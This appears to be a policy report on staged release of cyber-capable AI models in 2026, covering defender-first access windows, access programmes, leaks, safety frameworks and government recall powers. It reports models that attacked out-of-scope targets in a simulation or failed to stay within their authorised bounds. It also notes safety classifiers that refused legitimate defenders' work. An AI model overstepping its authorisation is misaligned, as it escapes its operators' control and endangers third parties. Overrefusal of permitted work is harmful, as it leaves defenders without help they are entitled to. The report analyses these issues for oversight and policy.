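When attacker and defender always have the same model, better models do the defender little good. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the attacker stays one generation behind, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26.

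For Mythos Preview, the best window before public release is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, it improves the defender's welfare by 3.48, about a quarter of its losses, and cuts the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Each week of delay is assumed to lower the developer's payoff by 0.05, or 1.2 over the whole window, so the developer's net gain is about 2.3.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the Red Queen's race to the defender's longer list of steps. Their own estimates suggest a second cause, which is that the models improved more at attacking than at patching:

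| Model on both sides | Average time for attacker to have an exploit | Average time for defender to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

With GPT-4o, the defender is slightly ahead. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch only roughly triple. A future model that mainly improved patching might therefore be safer to give to both sides at once.

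The game also suggests that help with patching would be most useful. The defender's ability to write and test patches affects the results more than any of the attacker's abilities. If users installed patches within about two weeks instead of nine, attackers would gain almost nothing by working backwards from the patches to find the flaws they fix.

### How far to trust the 168 days

Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success. Landolt and colleagues estimated them by having GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts, who read published test results and converted them into weekly chances. They then drew varying estimates to reflect the panel's disagreements. For each of the four model upgrades they studied, a defender-first window of some length was best in at least 80% of the draws, and for Mythos Preview it was best in 95%. But five characters played by one model probably share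 many of its errors. In the study by Murray and colleagues, human experts expected AI to add much more risk than simulated experts did.

The game also includes at most three flaws. Moving from one flaw to two lengthens the best window for Mythos Preview from 12 weeks to 24, so the game cannot show what the best window would be for the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported.

Two other inputs affect the length of the window. Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which an intermediate window was best in a test case. A higher cost would shorten the window. For patching time, they took an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw and assumed that every machine would have the patch by then. If users install the patch at a steady rate over those 63 days, the average wait is about 32 days, so patching in the game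 is faster than the industry average.

The defender in the game is also perfectly informed and can see how far the attacker has got with each flaw. Landolt and colleagues consider this a cautious assumption, because it makes the defender strong even without a head start. It is harder to defend the assumption that the attacker never gets the new model or one like it during the window, whether through a leak or a rival's release. The researchers say their work identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

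### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the possibility that attackers will get an equivalent model elsewhere. Withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute. A state agency or a large criminal group might steal the weights, copy the model by distillation, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. A small hospital's IT department can do few of these things, so withholding could delay the hospital more than its most capable attackers.

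Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate λ of obtaining a substitute. The chance that it still has none after t years is then e^(−λt). Releasing the model gives everyone access immediately, but it adds nothing for those who would have had a substitute by then anyway. If the full capability is worth q to a group, the expected gain from release, measured at time t, is

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

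In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Low-skill attackers have almost no other source, so their rate is close to zero. As a share of full capability, immediate release then adds:

| Time after release | Sophisticated attackers | Ordinary defenders | Low-skill attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
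| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but it helps low-skill attackers most. Whether release is worthwhile depends on how many people are in each group and what they do with the model. A hundred thousand low-skill attackers could do more harm than a few sophisticated ones, or much less if most of them soon lose interest.

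The comparison between defenders and sophisticated attackers can reverse if they find substitutes at different rates. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2. After one year, release has added 0.82 for the attackers and only 0.22 for the defenders. The comparison can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

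The baseline rates are illustrative. The AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months suggests that some attackers would find a substitute sooner than Commey assumes. If their average wait were six months, λ would be 2, and release would add only 0.14 after a year. But a model can be released well before people are able to use it. Commey points out that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which would rule out most small organisations that want to keep their data in-house.

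Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders get substitutes independently. But a new open-weight model becomes available to both on the same day, so the difference between their waiting times could be smaller than the formula gives.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

Commey also calculates the chance that defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window ends.

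Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate μ. The chance that they finish in a very short period dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute at that point is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over a window of τ years gives

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders take six months on average, μ is 2. The table compares this invented rate with Commey's baseline of 2.5 and a faster rate of 4, with λ at 0.95 throughout.

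| Length of window | μ = 2 | μ = 2.5 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 52% | 60% | 74% |
| 12 months | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| No limit | 68% | 72% | 81% |

At the slowest rate, even an endless window succeeds only 68% of the time, because attackers find a substitute first in the other 32%. Doubling the window from six months to twelve raises the chance of success from 52% to 64%, whereas doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 74%. A developer choosing between another six months of delay and hiring enough engineers to double the speed of repairs should generally hire the engineers.

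The 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues recommend would succeed about 50% of the time at the slowest rate. If attackers also found substitutes in six months on average, a six-month window would succeed 43% of the time, and no window, however long, would succeed more than 50% of the time. The formula describes one typical defender, and even if that defender finishes in time, organisations without access to the model may still be exposed.

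### When each release policy wins

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer never publishes the weights. Under the second policy, selected defenders use the model first and the developer publishes the weights later. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with few restrictions. For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits over time and subtracts the harm, including a one-time amount for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights.

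All four can be the best choice. He tested 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe misuse by low-skill attackers, and slow substitution by sophisticated ones | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | Fairly high misuse, but broad access is valuable enough to justify eventual release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
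| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse, and many independent defenders who put the model to good use | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Very low misuse, so safeguards mostly get in legitimate users' way | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from open weights, but the safeguards still deter some casual misuse. They are worth keeping if deterring that misuse prevents more harm than the safeguards cause by hindering defenders.

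The shares in the table depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. The baseline result is also close, and the best window in that case lasts 1.72 years, near the two-year maximum he allowed. He warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

The level of low-skill misuse affects the results more than the speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for low-skill misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter. Across the range for substitution speed, its share falls from 25.3% to 12.9%. Arguing for release because "China already has it" therefore addresses only part of the question. Withholding a model doesn't hinder a state that already has an equivalent,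 but it may still stop many amateurs.

The four policies leave out a common option, which is to give defenders access to a hosted model before opening it to the public. Commey's defender-first window always ends with the release of open weights, so his analysis cannot be used to decide how long a developer should wait before opening a hosted service to the public.

### Two access designs in 2026

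Within a week of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI announced different ways of giving defenders early access. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

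OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February. The company expected other developers to release many capable models soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted its own models to strengthen defence from the start. On 14 April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants prove their identity, and those who pass further checks can request more permissive models.

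| | Project Glasswing in April | Trusted Access for Cyber in April |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 50 organisations | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| Selection | Anthropic chose organisations responsible for critical software | Applicants passed identity and other checks |
| Main benefit | A more capable model that the public could not use | Fewer refusals from models that the public could already use |
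| Most restricted model | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4-Cyber |

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. This approach differed from Anthropic's, but the two companies were also giving out different things. Most people in OpenAI's programme got fewer refusals from a public model, so admitting the wrong person was less dangerous than giving that person Mythos Preview. At first, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

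OpenAI kept this structure for its next generation of models. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. A small group that protects critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could also help with authorised test attacks. OpenAI did not intend this version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In Landolt and colleagues' terms, Glasswing gave defenders a more capable model than attackers had, whereas Trusted Access mainly removed obstacles for defenders.

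Anthropic's design later became more like OpenAI's. In June, it added about 150 organisations to Glasswing and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with some high-risk cyber requests blocked. On 6 October, 182 days after Glasswing began, it expanded its existing programme for security professionals to three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets individuals, including volunteers who maintain free software, apply for the lowest level and aims to answer them within two days. The middle level is for organisations that mainly test systems by attacking them. The highest level covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and allows at most 25 users per organisation. Glasswing's members moved into this level.

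### Defenders left out

A small programme leaves out most of the people who need protection. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, which is one in a thousand if 200,000 needed access.

The number of members understates the protection, because one partner can fix software that millions of people use. Anthropic chose new partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. When a browser maker repairs a flaw, its users are safer even if they never use the AI model. A hospital that runs custom software or a company whose main weakness is a badly configured network gains much less from this approach.

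Developers can reach more defenders by giving them a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which the model, a successor to Mythos Preview, works in the background. Customers receive suggested patches or alerts but cannot ask for an exploit. This should reduce misuse, although a list of flaws is still dangerous if customers can scan other people's code. Anthropic says its scanning product is for code that customers own.

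Such products help only with the tasks their makers planned for. Commey recounts how Hugging Face, investigating the intrusion in July, had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial providers' models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. The safeguards hindered a victim during an emergency, though this case does not show how often such refusals happen. Commey suggests that providers offer identified responders an emergency mode, or that important organisations keep an approved open-weight model ready.

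Access is also of little use to defenders who lack the time to act on the results. Anthropic's first commitment to Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits. Credits can pay for a model to write a patch, but a maintainer still has to check it, so funding more of maintainers' time would probably help these projects more than further credits.

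### Leaks

A leak can shorten the period when defenders have access before everyone else. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. The paper adds that serious research into a system's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

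When partners use a hosted model, access is more likely to leak through a stolen or shared account. Partners' lists of unpatched flaws are also worth stealing, even for someone without access to the model.

Adding partners increases the risk of a leak. If each partner has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious leak during the window, the chance of at least one is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. The extra partners may still be worthwhile if they protect enough people, but the developer should consider the added risk when deciding whether to expand.

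Stronger account security reduces the chance of a leak from each partner. From June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use login methods that resist phishing. Anthropic's two higher access levels also require background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network traffic. Large companies can meet such conditions more easily than volunteers, so these rules may exclude some of the defenders who most need help.

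### Who chooses

OpenAI objected in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It proposed clear criteria and increasingly automated checks so that as many legitimate defenders as possible could take part. The objection applies most directly to programmes like the original Glasswing, whose organiser selected the members. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO reportedly got access only that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

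OpenAI's approach is fairer to an unknown researcher with no contacts at an AI company, but OpenAI still sets the criteria and decides who gets the most permissive models. Identity checks are a limited guide to behaviour because they only establish who someone is, so they work best when the developer also monitors use. Both companies therefore restrict customers who do not want their data stored, which disadvantages defenders who handle confidential material.

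Picking a small group by hand is easier to justify when a model is unusually dangerous and the developer doesn't yet know how people will use it. That justification weakens as the early-access period continues, and by October Anthropic had published detailed entry requirements. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the second application.

Commercial interests complicate the choice under either design. Restricting access lets a company sell a powerful model to customers who have few alternatives. For use after the credits ran out, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Axios points out that selective access brought in revenue while both companies were considering selling shares to the public. A developer earns this money whether or not the window protects anyone, so it may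 keep the window open too long. It may also close it too soon if a rival is about to take its customers. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, because the developer in their game weighs its own losses from delay and could choose a shorter window than society would want.

An outside body could decide who gets early access instead. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" for this, partly to protect auditors who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. For now, Anthropic reviews applications for its highest level of access together with the US government. This involves someone other than the seller, but also gives the US government a say over which foreign power companies can use the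 tools.

### When to end the window

A fixed period of early access can end before defenders have finished their work or continue after it has stopped helping them. Commey recommends tying each release to results, such as tested patches and the share of important software that has been patched. The developer would also reconsider when a comparable foreign model appears, when running such models becomes much cheaper, or when partners fail to make the repairs they promised.

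Once attackers have an equivalent model, limiting access to selected defenders does little except put the others at a disadvantage. The developer may still have reason to block dangerous requests from the public, because low-skill attackers may be unable to use the equivalent model. The developer can keep those safeguards while giving many more verified defenders access.

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. That would give Glasswing's partners a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from its launch, provided nobody leaked the model or released an equivalent sooner. To tell whether partners are using that time well, outsiders would need regular figures on how many have fixed their serious flaws and how many of their users have installed the patches. Without such records, as Commey argues, nobody can tell whether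 early access gave partners a real head start or was a privilege that protected no one.

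## How developers and governments decided in 2026

Leading AI developers publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to release, so outsiders can compare a company's decisions with its promises. Four cases from 2026 allow this comparison. The US government had Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking functions restricted, and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model and separately held back general releases.

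### What the written policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, makes benefits part of the decision to develop or deploy a model. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its deployed models and some internal ones, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It does not have to quantify either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide what the company may develop or deploy.

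If Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Anthropic must also assess the total risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge when it is significant, even if rivals' models make the added risk small. This makes it harder to hide total risk that grows through small increases, but Anthropic does not commit to a limit on the total.

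Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise, arguing that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped. Its remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose use in research plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

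If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic must match their precautions before going ahead. Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind. This is the hardest case and a likely one, since Amodei says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

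The threshold for these commitments may be near. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. Anthropic's test is stricter, because it compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The commitments to delay still did not apply unless that part was the threshold for automated research.

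*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that Anthropic's honesty about its constraints is better than promises a company would not keep. It also warns that other developers may use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, and for a model with "Critical" capability it must have them during development too. The company's leadership decides whether to accept any remaining risk on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee can overrule the leadership. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging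 Face intrusion.

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared.

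Staying ahead of the rival is a weak condition. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could weaken its own to 61% and still meet the condition. The condition on overall risk offers more protection, but two developers could each satisfy it by treating the other's release as inevitable.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body must find the safety argument for a dangerous model adequate before the model's general release. Google recommends some of the safeguards to the whole industry, and warns that whether it adopts them itself may depend on what other developers do.

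The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk meets those criteria. Otherwise it has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

| Policy | Do benefits count? | Who accepts the residual risk? | Can rivals' releases loosen the standard? |
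|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, but no figure required | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk is central | Yes, because the commitments to delay depend on rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No estimate required | Leadership, which a board committee can overrule | Yes, on four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No estimate required | Internal governance body | Yes, because adoption may depend on others |
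| EU code, July 2025 | No estimate required | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | No clause allows it |

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, its public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on 9 June. On 12 June the US government directed the company to withdraw it, concerned that people could bypass its safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that other models had found the same flaws. It restored Fable 5 around 1 July with a stricter misuse classifier, which also blocks harmless work more often.

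The reply is Anthropic's own claim, and the company had a commercial reason to make it. If it is right, the withdrawal took little away from attackers. But two models can find the same flaw at very different costs. Suppose Fable 5 finds a flaw in half of its attempts and another model finds it in one attempt in 50. At $50 an attempt, an attacker would spend $100 on average with Fable 5 and $2,500 with the other model.

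Such a comparison can also make the weaker model look more capable than it is if testers who know where the flaw is tell it which file to read. To check Anthropic's claim, an outsider would need each model's success rate, costs and instructions. They would also need to know whether attackers could get past the other models' safeguards as easily.

A bypass alone would not have justified the order either. People can get around the safeguards of most hosted models, so withdrawing every model with a bypass would remove nearly all of them. A good case for withdrawal would depend on how much skill the bypass took, how many kinds of dangerous request it opened up, and what it let attackers do that they could not do with a substitute.

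Users lost the model for about 19 days. If it was worth, for illustration, $2 billion a year more to them than the best alternative, and none of the work could wait, the withdrawal cost them about $104 million.

The stricter classifier does continuing harm by refusing more legitimate requests. If a service received 10 million legitimate requests a day, raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% would make it refuse 50,000 more of them a day. At that rate, the extra refusals would take about ten years to equal those from a 19-day shutdown. By this count the shutdown did far more harm, but the count understates the harm from the classifier because many of the extra refusals would fall on defenders.

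Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the order prevented an attack. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within days and bring it back with changes, but anyone who had used the model during its first three days to find flaws still had the results.

### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it named Astra as its first model at that level. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

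OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber capabilities. Defenders outside that group lose some of the model's value, but programmers, researchers and most other users keep nearly everything they wanted from it. This restriction does much less harm than withholding the model would, provided that OpenAI can recognise dangerous requests and the approved testers keep their accounts secure.

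Independent evidence of another danger became public only on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Astra often attacked out-of-scope targets in a simulation. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for that test, so the result does not show how often the public version would do this. But nobody had asked the model to attack those targets, and safeguards that block dangerous requests may not stop a model from going beyond its instructions while carrying out a harmless request.

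KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

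A developer can more easily release a model with restrictions when the danger comes from particular requests. If the model might instead exceed its authority during ordinary work, the developer would have to restrict nearly everything it does as an agent, and that work provides much of its value. This could explain why OpenAI restricted one model and shelved the other, though OpenAI has not said so.

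The decision is hard to judge without knowing how often each model overstepped. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market as the substitute for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving the newer model protected people if it overstepped more often or could do more damage when it did, but left customers with the riskier model if it behaved better than GPT-6 Astra. Publishing results for both models on the same test would settle this without revealing how anyone could misuse them.

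When OpenAI shelved the release, its customers lost only the improvement over GPT-6 Astra, but the company may have lost more because Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. The decision is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. It is weaker evidence that the public became safer, because a developer can still use a shelved model internally. The intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, came from a test and did not require a public release.

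### Anthropic's two delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced two delays at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold, for no fixed length of time, until it gets better at detecting misuse.

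Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported the two separately, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly referred to a delay in training. But the summary published with Johnson's article described a six-week delay in the model's release. A reader of that summary could expect the new model in January, when its training may only be starting.

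The hold on releases is meant to stop customers from misusing finished models, but it does not reduce the risks of using those models inside Anthropic. The pretraining delay addresses dangers that begin before release, such as theft of the weights or a model that acts against its makers' intentions. It does not make the models already on sale safer.

Anthropic said that no particular incident prompted the pretraining delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes how the company is using the time. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training and use, and was reviewing its training data. Small-scale research continued. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

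Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading US developers are so close together and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay could erase nearly half of that lead. The delay is more significant still if, as METR estimates, the pace of progress has doubled, because six weeks of work then produces about as much progress as 12 weeks did a year before.

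*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, which said that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough.

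How much the public lost from the hold on releases is also uncertain. According to the same post, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers had recent models in the meantime. They lost only the difference between those models and the ones Anthropic held back, which nobody outside the company can measure.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During this period, staff may use the model for safety and security research, but not for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants this to be a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successors without human involvement. He proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

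The proposed rule would restrict a developer much more than Anthropic's experiment does. If a company finished a frontier model every four months, the experiment's 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research about 12% of the time. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out half to three quarters of the time. Both rules depend on distinguishing capability research from safety research, and some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, could count as both.

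Some critics think such measures fall far short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reads Amodei as claiming that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. The blogger agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems of today's systems, but expects them to be inadequate for superintelligence. Someone who shares that view would want to know what evidence would make Anthropic stop altogether, but Amodei says only that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

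### Missing figures for benefits

None of the four decisions appears to have come with a published estimate of what users gained or lost. The developers described some of their own losses. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and of giving up revenue and parts of Anthropic's commercial lead, but these sacrifices do not measure what users lost.

When developers do describe benefits, they tend to describe those of AI as a whole. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that preceded the November one, says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much medical work, if any, its hold on general releases delays.

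The published risk estimates are also hard to use, because their main claims are made in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes certain harms from misaligned models as "low" and a hidden, severe form of misalignment as "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%. For a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, the first reader would expect a loss of $5 billion and the second $100 million, so both could accept the report's claims and still disagree about whether to deploy.

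Outside review only partly makes up for this, because checking a company's reasoning about risk does not establish whether the benefits outweigh that risk. Anthropic's policy requires external review when a report on a highly capable model omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which may be private. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

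A developer could fill much of the gap from its own usage records. For a six-week hold, it could publish how many customers were waiting, what they used instead, and which tasks could not be postponed. Even an estimate of the loss with a tenfold range would show whether the people deciding had the same size of loss in mind.

### Government power to block or recall a model

With the Fable 5 order, a government was deciding whether the public could use a model. Amodei wants the law to provide for such decisions. Under the principles in his November essay, a government body or approved outside testers would examine advanced models. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could then follow clear procedures to stop a model's training, internal use or general release. Developers would also have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.

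The scope of that power matters as much as its strength. A government that can block only public releases could not have prevented the 2026 intrusions that arose during developers' own tests. A recall order comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights, so the authorities would have to act before the release.

The case for public power rests mainly on who bears the damage. A developer that pays for only a small part of it can profit from leaving a failing system in use, and a government can order a withdrawal that the developer has no commercial reason to make. Officials will also make mistakes, but they can make a good many before the power does more harm than good. In the earlier example, where a deployment had a 20% chance of failing, it was worth 40 without any recall and 76 with a perfect one. Suppose officials recall 90% of the failing deployments after one period,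 and also wrongly recall 10% of the sound ones for good. The value is then

0.8 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10) + 0.2 × (0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−200)) = 65.2

which is still well above 40. Officials would have to recall more than 45% of the sound deployments before it would be better not to have the power at all. A wrongful recall that ends after a few weeks does less damage than a permanent one, so for temporary orders the limit would be higher.

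This result assumes that officials make honest mistakes. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, disputes this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects established companies to shape the rules, because they can afford the lawyers. Both worries are reasonable. An official could use a recall order to punish a company that displeased the government, or to help its competitor, and strict testing rules may be easier for a giant company to meet than for a new one. Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier, so small companies would be exempt until they approached it.

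The objections apply more to secret or open-ended orders than to the power itself. A government could limit abuse by publishing its evidence, except for details that would help attackers, and by letting the developer appeal to a court. Emergency orders could lapse after two weeks unless officials justified an extension. Under these rules, the order against Fable 5 could still have taken effect within days, but the government would have had to defend it in public before the 19 days were over.

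EU law already includes a power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission may first discuss remedies with the provider, which can then make binding commitments instead. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The procedure is more predictable than a sudden directive, but each stage takes time, and attackers can use a dangerous model throughout.

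In the United States, the main alternative so far is self-regulation. Anthropic and other leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to police their own models. Amodei's proposals go further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have shown interest in a bill, but the White House may resist.

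Anthropic has not been entirely consistent on government powers to block AI deployments. A draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. According to thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a deployment. In the November essay, Amodei called for federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and for companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they had obeyed the rules. The detailed wording of the next bill Anthropic backs, especially the standard of proof officials would have to meet, would be good evidence of what it supports.

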